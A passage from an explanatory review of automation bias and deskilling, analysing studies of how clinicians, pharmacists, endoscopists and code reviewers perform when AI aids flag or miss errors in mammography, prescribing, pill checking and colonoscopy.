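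Overall, the AI helped the pathologists, who recognised 82.7% of the carcinomas without it and 88.8% with it. But the AI misclassified six of the 39 carcinoma slides, and the pathologists missed the carcinoma in 19 of their 48 readings of those six slides with AI. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had recognised the carcinoma without AI.

Only those five readings are evidence of harm, because the other 14 misses also happened without AI. The net loss on the six slides is therefore at most five readings in 48, or about 10 percentage points. It would be smaller if any pathologist recognised a carcinoma with AI that they had missed without it. Some of the five diagnoses might also have changed anyway, because people vary from one reading to the next.

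This loss is much smaller than the one Taib and colleagues measured, possibly because all six wrong diagnoses came with a low confidence score as a warning to be careful. Some less experienced pathologists accepted the diagnosis despite the warning. The AI also gave a diagnosis for every slide, so its mistakes were wrong advice rather than missing prompts. The study is therefore closer to the experiments on wrong diagnoses in the simulated process plant than to those on unmarked cancers.

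### The net effect in Swedish screening

Reader studies include many AI errors so that researchers have enough to measure. MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, instead tested whether AI improves screening as a whole. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI gave each woman's mammograms a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read them, and marked suspicious findings.

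Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with earlier findings from the trial, as Sánchez reports them.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
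| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. The final analysis mainly tested whether AI led to more interval cancers, since these include cancers that readers overlooked at screening. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore did not show that AI-supported reading was better by this measure, only that it was not unacceptably worse. Ecancer, a cancer news site, nevertheless presented the difference as a reduction due to AI.

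The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The trial counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds (interval cancers) as missed, so sensitivity is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that screening found. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other extra cancers might include some that would have been found at the next screening round, when treatment could have been harder, and some that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found harmless cancers.

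MASAI is strong evidence that a well-designed combination of AI and radiologists can perform at least as well as two radiologists, with much less work. As the formula for the net effect shows, the radiologists could still have become much worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses. The trial cannot measure any such decline, because it did not have radiologists read the same mammograms with the AI's output hidden. It also changed how many radiologists read each case, so the results don't isolate the effect of the marks.

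Still, the trial's results limit how much harm the effect could have done there. When the AI gave a woman a low risk score, only one radiologist read her mammograms, so nobody else was likely to catch a cancer that both the AI and that radiologist missed. If this had happened often enough to outweigh the benefits, interval cancers should have increased noticeably.

The result applies to one AI system in one country's programme. England has started a larger trial called EDITH, a £10 million study of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun. A trial of that size will include many cancers that AI fails to mark. Its organisers could measure how many of those cancers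 radiologists miss in ordinary screening because of the AI's marks, by having different radiologists read a random sample of mammograms with and without them.

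## Prescribing medicines with automatic safety alerts

Prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's record and a set of rules. It can warn the doctor that two drugs interact, that a dose is too high, or that the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes something equivalent. The warning typically appears as soon as the doctor enters the order, so if nothing appears, the doctor may assume that the software has checked the order and found it safe. But an unsafe order can also produce no warning, because the software has no rule for the problem, the patient's allergy is missing from the record, or the alert has malfunctioned.

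### Medical students and failed alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each case had a short patient history and a list of medicines, one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient. Students had to prescribe the others and leave that one out. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Students could look up any medicine in a reference built into the software.

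In three cases, the software gave an alert for the unsafe medicine only. In another three, it missed the unsafe medicine and gave a false alarm for a safe one. In the remaining three, students knew they had no alerts. The researchers randomised which cases came with which alerts for each student, so differences in the difficulty of the errors are unlikely to explain the results. The last column of the table shows how often students left out the safe medicine chosen for the false alarm.

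| Alerts | Prescribed the unsafe medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Failed | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students found about half of the unsafe medicines when they had no alerts, but only 22% when the alerts failed. They missed 58% more errors when the alerts failed than when they had no alerts. The article gives the increase as 28.7%, but that figure is the difference in percentage points.

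Correct alerts reduced missed errors by 40.8 percentage points. Ignoring false alarms, the formula for the net effect implies that the software would need to flag about 41% of errors for this gain to offset the loss. If every missed error comes with a false alarm, as it did here, and leaving out a needed medicine is as bad as prescribing an unsafe one, the software would need to get about two-thirds of cases right.

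The false alarms also make the omission effect harder to interpret. Students may have noticed that each case contained one error, assumed the false alarm had identified it and stopped looking. A fourth condition, in which the software missed the error and gave no alert, would have shown the effect of the missing alert alone.

The researchers had told students that the alerts were "highly accurate", though occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check. But the alerts failed in half of the cases that had them, so students had reason to rely on them too much, like the mammogram readers who didn't know their program had become less sensitive.

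Few of the students had training in electronic prescribing, and they missed half of the errors even without alerts. Experienced doctors might rely on the software less, but their performance could also drop more, as with the students with high verbal scores who used a spelling checker.

### What students looked up

The software recorded which medicines students looked up and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, found that fewer students looked up the unsafe medicine when the alerts failed than when there were none. When students used the reference at all, they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts and 26.6% with failed alerts, even though the false alarm gave them a reason to look something up.

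Looking up the right medicine did not always help. Without alerts, 35% of students missed the error despite opening the page that would have revealed it, and 46% did when the alerts failed. Some students in the simulated process plant also opened all the necessary readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Because the same students worked with and without alerts, the alerts probably caused the drop in checking. The evidence that the drop in checking caused all of the extra errors is weaker. Students who looked things up for longer made fewer errors, but careful students may both check more and notice more.

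### When checking takes more mental work

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, proposed that people check an automated aid less when its verification complexity is high, meaning that checking whether the aid is right takes a lot of mental work. An operator can check a gauge at a glance, but to check whether prescribing software has missed something, a doctor has to look up each medicine and compare its warnings with the patient's illnesses, test results and other medicines.

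Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies, only six of them from health care. Many human factors researchers believed that automation bias occurred only when people did several tasks at once, as in the experiments where people monitored gauges well if they had nothing else to do. They found that it also occurred in single tasks, which typically involved diagnosis and were hard to check. The work of checking could explain both findings if it adds up across simultaneous tasks. However, few of the studies had tested statistically whether people made more errors with the aid than without it. Diagnosis also differs from monitoring in other ways, and a review cannot easily separate their effects from those of the work of checking.

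The prescribing experiment tested more directly whether people check less when there is more to check. In each alert condition, students had one long case with eight medicines and two short cases with three each. If people check less in longer cases, failed alerts should have done more harm there. But 75.0% of students missed the error in the long case and 79.2% missed it in the short case without an interruption, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the other short case, the software interrupted students with a dose calculation, which made no significant difference either.

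One possible reason is that the long cases were not much harder. Without alerts, students missed about as many errors in the long cases as in the short ones, although they found the long cases more demanding. Another possible reason is that students missed so many errors in the short cases that they could not have missed many more in the long ones.

Case length does seem to have affected checking. By a rough calculation from the published averages, students spent about 55 seconds on the reference in a short case (about 18 per medicine) and 63 seconds in a long one (about eight per medicine). Yet they were about as likely to look up the unsafe medicine in long cases as in short ones.

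The long cases mainly required more checks rather than harder ones. Bailey and Scerbo, as Lyell and colleagues note, made each check harder. Participants monitored either gauges with marked danger zones or bare numbers whose limits they had to remember, and they did worse with the numbers. This result supports the idea of verification complexity better than the prescribing experiment does.

In another analysis of the prescribing experiment, students who missed errors had a lower mental load than those who found them. This was also unexpected, because the researchers had suspected that a high load made students rely on the alerts. Perhaps the students who missed errors had a lower load because they were putting less effort into checking.

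Making an aid's output easier to check may not be enough. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with 70.8% accuracy alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model gave a wrong answer to a question that a physician had answered correctly alone, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time if the model's answer had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. A citation gives the reader something to check, but it may also make checking seem unnecessary. The wrong answers with citations may also have been more plausible even without them, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

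### Alerts that doctors override

Doctors often override safety alerts. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, prescribers complained that excessive alerts distracted them but also saw a risk of relying too much on the software. A doctor can dismiss most alerts as irrelevant and still assume that an order is safe if it triggers no alert.

Overriding a correct alert differs from missing an error that the software didn't flag, because only in the first case has the doctor seen a warning. Hospitals can count overrides in the software's records and ask an expert whether they were justified, but those records don't include errors that the software missed. Reducing false alarms may persuade doctors to take the remaining alerts more seriously, but it gives them no reason to look harder when there is no alert.

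Lyell's students made both mistakes. They overrode 8.3% of the correct alerts, often because the patient already took the medicine or needed it for their condition. They gave similar reasons for overriding some of the false alarms, so they evidently had trouble telling correct alerts from false ones. Each student was due to see only three false alarms, too few to show how doctors respond after months of them.

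A hospital can set its software to warn about every possible interaction or only about the most dangerous ones. Suppose doctors write 10,000 prescriptions, 100 of which contain an error, and miss 80% of the errors the software doesn't flag. The table uses invented numbers to compare a high threshold for alerts with a low one.

| Number of prescriptions (invented numbers) | High threshold | Low threshold, 10% of correct alerts overridden | Low threshold, 50% of correct alerts overridden |
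|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors flagged | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Errors flagged but overridden | 6 | 9 | 45 |
| Errors unflagged and missed | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| All errors that remain | 38 | 17 | 53 |

The low threshold cuts the number of unflagged errors that doctors miss from 32 to eight, but its overall effect on patient safety depends on how doctors respond to the false alarms. If they still act on 90% of correct alerts, as they do with the high threshold, the low threshold leaves fewer than half as many errors in total. If they act on only 50%, it leaves more errors than the high threshold does. Doctors must act on more than two-thirds of correct alerts for the low threshold to be better, which may be difficult when only 4% of alerts are correct, compared with 38% at the high threshold.

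The share of unflagged errors that doctors miss may also change. With the low threshold, only about one in 800 orders without an alert contains an error, compared with one in 250 with the high threshold, so doctors have more reason to trust the absence of an alert. A lower threshold is meant to reduce missed errors, but the false alarms it adds can also draw attention away from everything else. Gadala and colleagues cite a mammography experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2001) in which readers missed more possible cancers in unmarked areas when the detection program gave more false prompts.

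### Pharmacists checking filled bottles

Before a patient receives a medicine, a pharmacist checks that the bottle contains the right pills. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested an AI that helps with this check. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures, 100 times with the AI and 100 times without. The AI showed whether features such as colour and shape matched. Half of the pharmacists also saw a graph of the AI's certainty.

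Without AI, pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles. When the AI correctly advised rejection, they rejected 91.8% without the graph and 96.1% with it. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, they rejected 76.7% without the graph and 83.3% with it.

Lester and colleagues concluded that showing the AI's uncertainty protects against wrong approvals. But each pharmacist saw only two of these, so the percentages represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30, a difference of just two decisions. Overall, the pharmacists rejected 80% of the bottles the AI had wrongly approved, almost the same as without AI, though with only 60 decisions the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The two halves of the experiment also used different pictures.

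If there really was little or no harm, verification complexity may explain why. The pharmacists could check the AI by comparing two pictures for a few seconds, while Lyell's students had to look up medicines and reason about a patient. The pharmacists were also professionals, and the AI gave them frequent false alarms, which may have kept them suspicious. The researchers had chosen pictures that lowered the AI's accuracy from about 98% to 79%. In ordinary use, wrong approvals would be rarer and pharmacists might be less prepared for them.

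An approval may be more persuasive when pharmacists have filled the bottle themselves and believe they did it correctly. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, studied this kind of false reassurance with 35 students and a puzzle about rotated objects. Students chose one of five pictures, and a program then showed which object it had recognised in their choice. When students had chosen wrongly and the program mistook their choice for the right object, 24.2% of their final decisions were correct, compared with 62.7% when it mistook their choice for another wrong object. But the second kind of mistake still warned students that they had chosen wrongly. The study had no comparison group working without the program, so the gap reflects both the harm of false reassurance and the benefit of an accidental warning.

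In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 pharmacists check bottles with and without AI. Their published analysis covers how much the pharmacists trusted the AI after each decision, but not how many wrongly filled bottles the pharmacists missed.

### Language models that check treatment

Newer systems use language models to look for problems that fixed rules might miss. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 91 cases from 16 medical specialties. Pharmacists working with a language model detected about 32% more medication problems than pharmacists working alone, according to a 2026 review, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*. Despite this overall gain, the pharmacists using the model could have done worse on the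 problems it missed.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a larger study in Kenyan clinics, covered 39,849 patient visits and 106 clinicians, some of whom had a language model that checked their decisions. Clinicians with the model made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. If they became worse at catching errors the model didn't flag, that loss was evidently smaller than the gain from the errors it did flag, as in the Swedish screening trial.

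The clinics' safety reports included no cases where the model's advice actively caused harm. Such reports can show when a clinician followed wrong advice, but they are unlikely to show when the model missed an error that the clinician would have caught without it.

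## Finding polyps after months of AI assistance

The mammogram and prescribing experiments mostly tested people while an aid was running. Colonoscopy researchers have mainly studied skill loss, meaning whether people who get used to an aid perform worse without it.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The endoscopist looks mainly for adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, and can remove most of them during the procedure.

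The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But nobody knows how many adenomas a patient has, so a falling rate may mean that endoscopists are overlooking more adenomas or that their patients have fewer.

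Polyp-detection software analyses the video in real time and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some programs also make a sound. The software can only check what the camera shows, so it cannot mark a polyp behind a fold that the endoscopist never inspects. A polyp can go unflagged either because the software failed to detect it on the screen or because it never appeared there.

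*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Results in everyday practice are less consistent. At Zhou's hospital, the rates were 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without. Many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI prevents bowel cancers.

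### A drop at four Polish centres

Debate about skill loss grew rapidly after Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced polyp-detection software in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the equipment automatically switched the software on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the software.

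The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After they started using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

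Other measures changed less clearly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. They found cancer in six patients before AI arrived and in eight afterwards. If they did get worse, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous adenomas, although advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to rule out a change in how well endoscopists detected them.

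Among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average number detected was 1.9 in both periods, which is a little surprising if endoscopists were overlooking more. By a rough calculation, they would have had to overlook about a third of the adenomas they used to find for the detection rate to fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. If they had overlooked them at random, the average should have dropped to about 1.6, which the confidence interval only just allows. An unchanged average fits better with fewer patients having adenomas in the later period, or with endoscopists examining some patients poorly and the rest as well as before.

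The results also varied by centre. The table works out the later rates from the published totals.

| Centre | Adenoma detection rate before AI arrived | Rate afterwards, with AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |
| All | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |

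Most of the drop came from centres 1 and 3, which had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists with higher rates had more to lose, as did the best mammogram readers and the students with high verbal scores. They also mention regression to the mean, which means that a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three. That could explain why the centres became more alike, but it would explain the overall drop only if the four centres' combined rate happened to be unusually high in the autumn.

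The drop was also concentrated in a small group of endoscopists. The five women's combined detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody has proposed a convincing reason why AI would harm women's detection more. When a few people or places account for most of a change, something specific to them may have caused it.

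### Other explanations for the drop

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to examine more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy, many of them from waiting lists. The analysis included 795 of these colonoscopies from before the centres introduced AI and 1,382 from afterwards, 734 of which used AI.

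In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. This is possible, but the figures don't include the screening procedures that the centres had stopped doing, so the total workload may have risen much less. A change in the patients seems a more serious problem, because people from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas than those examined promptly.

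After AI was introduced, more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas, but the patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The researchers adjusted for sex and age, though they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They also had no record of why 37% of the patients had a colonoscopy. Zhou thinks the patients probably also differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

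Zhou also found it unclear how patients entered the group examined without AI after its introduction, and whether the trial had randomised all of them. If staff knew which days were AI-free, they could have booked certain patients for those days. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 patients to the earlier group, which would be a surprising coincidence if each had included everyone eligible over three months.

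The study has no data on how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how many polyps they find. If they spent less time after AI was introduced, they may have picked up the habit from using it or had fuller schedules.

Results from the days when the AI was on provide a partial check on these explanations. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, though this difference could be chance. The same software had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial, so the rate with AI should have been about 34% if nothing else had changed in Poland. Whatever lowered detection therefore seems to have affected the days with AI too. This could have happened if patients had fewer adenomas or if endoscopists had started to search less carefully whether the AI was on or off, but not if detection fell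 only when the AI was off.

Based on these figures, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the endoscopists in the comparison had become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this depends on whether those endoscopists had used AI before, which would need to be checked for each trial.

If the endoscopists did get worse, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. They did 648 of the analysed colonoscopies without AI in the later period, not far below the 795 in the earlier one, and each averaged only about 39 with AI. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Such a change can happen quickly and may reverse just as quickly.

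van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, they argue, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals make sure that doctors can still work without the tool. But if endoscopists had used the freed attention to expose more of the lining, they should have found more adenomas with AI than before it arrived. They found slightly fewer, unless a change in the patients hid the benefit.

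The letter recommends that endoscopists regularly perform procedures with the AI switched off. The Polish endoscopists already did nearly half of theirs that way, so if AI did cause the drop, this was not enough to prevent it.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to find out whether the effect is real. The discussion in their article is less cautious and says that exposure to AI "reduced" detection. Sánchez also treats before-and-after comparisons like this one as a signal to investigate. Detection rates from similar Polish centres without AI that winter would be a useful check. If their rates also fell, AI was probably not the cause.

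### Three years at one Japanese centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of its examination rooms had AI, and staff divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it on similar patients. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed these colonoscopies.

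The researchers tracked performance over time by keeping a running total of successes and failures measured against a benchmark. A lasting improvement or decline appears as a bend in the resulting curve. They tracked high detectors, whose adenoma detection rate had been at least 25% before AI was introduced, separately from low detectors.

High detectors got better at working without AI over the three years, and low detectors showed no significant change. Regression to the mean should have made the high detectors look worse, so it cannot explain their improvement.

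Whether AI taught them anything is less clear. Endoscopists can improve over three years for many reasons, and the study compared procedures done with and without AI rather than comparing endoscopists who had used AI to those who never had. Ordinary learning could have produced the improvement or hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. The researchers also excluded about 70% of the patients the centre examined in those years, partly by leaving out procedures done by beginners.

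*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not cause skill loss. It also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system, who have an interest in a reassuring result. The editorial wrongly says that the drop in the Polish study was largest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 endoscopists in that study were highly experienced.

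*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, raises another objection. Endoscopists found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may draw endoscopists' attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones.

If so, this would be a serious drawback of using the software. But an invasive cancer is usually much harder to overlook than a small polyp, so distraction alone seems unlikely to have halved the number found. The centre did not randomise patients, and more people with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching. In the pooled randomised trials that Zhou cites, endoscopists found advanced adenomas or cancers in a larger share of patients with AI (12.7%) than without it (11.5%).

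### Before, during and after AI in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori is an author of both this study and the Polish one, so the two results do not come from competing research groups.

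The Norwegian researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. They expected AI to raise this share and the improvement to last after they removed the AI.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, with AI compared with before | Odds ratio, after AI compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
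| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.92 (0.76 to 1.12) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they were using it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. After the researchers removed the AI, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start.

The inexperienced group's odds ratio of 1.03 shows almost no lasting gain after AI, although its rate rose to 36.3%. The two measures differ because different endoscopists did most of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the seven, who had all started with below-average rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase, so the group's average rose even though its members had not improved much. The odds ratio accounts for this by comparing endoscopists with themselves.

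Pedersen and colleagues also classify the endoscopists individually, counting six who lost skill, five who gained skill and two who stayed the same. These labels mean little, because with 100 colonoscopies in each phase, an endoscopist's detection rate can easily change by 12 percentage points by chance.

The fixed order of the phases is a bigger weakness. The inexperienced endoscopists' colonoscopies in the last phase took place, on average, about 17 months after those in the first. Trainees normally improve over such a period, which could have cancelled out a loss caused by AI. Their patients in the last phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make finding polyps more likely. A control group that never used AI would have shown how much trainees improve without it. The study can't show whether people who learn with AI from the start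 ever acquire the skill, a question researchers have also studied among programmers.

The experienced endoscopists are less likely to have been learning, and they averaged about 180 colonoscopies with AI, far more than the Polish endoscopists. But the AI did not help them find more polyps while it was on. Some endoscopists disliked the sound it made, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced ones may have been reluctant to use it. If they paid little attention to the AI, they had little reason to change how they searched.

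### Do the Polish and Norwegian results conflict?

One study reports a significant decline and the other does not, but their confidence intervals overlap. The odds ratio's interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89 in the Polish study and from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian one. An odds ratio of 0.8 lies within both and would lower a detection rate of 28% to about 24%. The Norwegian study therefore doesn't rule out a decline that would matter to patients and hospitals.

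By a simple calculation, a gap this large between the two odds ratios would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the true effects were the same. If the Norwegian result includes inexperienced as well as experienced endoscopists, its odds ratio is 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) and the probability falls to about 4%. The difference may well be real, but the two studies also measured different things.

The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may affect people only while they are using it regularly, which would fit both results. It would also mean that the Polish endoscopists had changed their habits or expectations without any lasting loss of skill.

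The outcome measures differ as well. The Polish rate counted pathologist-confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian rate counted any polyp that the endoscopist judged to be at least 5 mm across. If AI makes endoscopists overlook mainly tiny adenomas, that could lower the Polish rate but would not lower the Norwegian one. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland held steady, which is consistent with this possibility.

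The simplest possibility is that AI had little or no effect in either country and the Polish rate fell because the patients changed. The evidence cannot settle this, but on balance it weighs against a large, lasting loss of skill. A better trial would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it on similar patients.

### Polyps that the AI misses while it is on

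The main results of all three studies are about performance without the AI, so they do not show how many polyps endoscopists miss when the AI is on but fails to mark them.

To infer from a decline on days without AI that endoscopists also miss more polyps on days with it, one has to assume that they search the same way on both kinds of day and that the decline affects polyps the AI leaves unmarked. Endoscopists who know the AI is off may make a special effort, in which case they would miss even more unmarked polyps when it is on. Or they may be less motivated without it, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, and search perfectly well when it is on. It could also be that endoscopists have become worse only at finding small polyps that the AI reliably marks. The loss would then matter on days without AI but hardly at all on days with it.

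To find out, researchers could run the software in the background during some colonoscopies without showing its boxes, so that they know which polyps it would have missed. They could then compare how often endoscopists find such polyps with and without the boxes. A second endoscopist would have to examine the same patients again straight away to find the polyps that both the software and the first endoscopist had missed.

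### Where endoscopists look

The closest evidence so far comes from eye tracking. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 doctors and nurses, ten of whom were novices. Each person watched the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with the AI's boxes and once without, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each, and the other 12 contained only false alarms.

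Participants' eyes travelled a median of 249 cm without the boxes and 233 cm with them. In the videos without polyps, where people had to keep searching, the distance fell by 11%, from 369 to 330 cm. Troya and colleagues think that participants kept their gaze in one place while waiting for a box to appear, and so could miss a polyp that the software did not mark. In a letter published alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov go further and describe endoscopists as looking for markings instead of polyps.

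Participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the AI's boxes. They also took about 3 seconds to react either way, although the software found polyps in a median of 1.2 seconds. These results don't suggest that participants simply waited for the boxes, since they should then have pressed the button soon after one appeared. The clearest harm was an increase in commission errors. Participants mistook normal lining for a polyp in a median of six videos with the boxes and four without. The study was a poor test of omission errors, because people found nearly every polyp anyway and there are no separate results for polyps that the software missed.

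A shorter eye path may not be a bad sign. The videos were the same length with and without boxes, so participants who moved their eyes less also moved them more slowly on average. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* links slow eye movements to finding more adenomas. It estimates that people may fail to recognise a lesion unless they keep their eyes on it for at least a tenth of a second, so they can miss a polyp when their eyes jump across it.

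Which parts of the screen endoscopists neglect may matter more. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news item from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomised trial of a system that tracked endoscopists' eyes and guided their gaze towards the edges of the screen. The 18 endoscopists found adenomas in 53.3% of patients with guidance and 39.2% without it, in about the same time. They knew when they had the guidance, which may have made them try harder, and it did not increase detection of advanced adenomas. Still, the result suggests that software which keeps people's eyes away from the edges could make them miss polyps. Troya and colleagues measured how far the eyes moved, but showed where they went only in an example from one expert and one novice.

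Studies of recorded videos also cannot show whether an endoscopist who sees no box moves on sooner or leaves a fold unexamined, because people watching a video cannot steer the camera. Researchers have begun to collect gaze data during real procedures. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* (2025) includes 43 recordings of endoscopists working with AI and 37 without it. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* is the registry entry for a completed Dutch study of 52 patients. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) also covers real procedures, but it is about false alarms. To learn about unflagged polyps, researchers would have to search such recordings for polyps that appeared on the screen without a box, then check whether the endoscopist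 looked at them and moved on.

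## Reviewing code after an automated review

In most software teams, developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, and a colleague reviews each one before the team merges it into the main code. The reviewer looks for bugs and for code that will be hard to maintain, comments on particular lines, and approves the change or asks for corrections. Automated reviewers now write such comments too. A human reviewer who sees the automated comments before reading the code may look less carefully at the lines without comments.

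### An experiment with 48 planted issues

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, review short programs such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it, and the rest were functional bugs.

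The developers completed 72 reviews, 24 of them alone, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers presented as machine-written. They could delete or reword the comments they received and add their own. They reviewed each program the same number of times in each condition.

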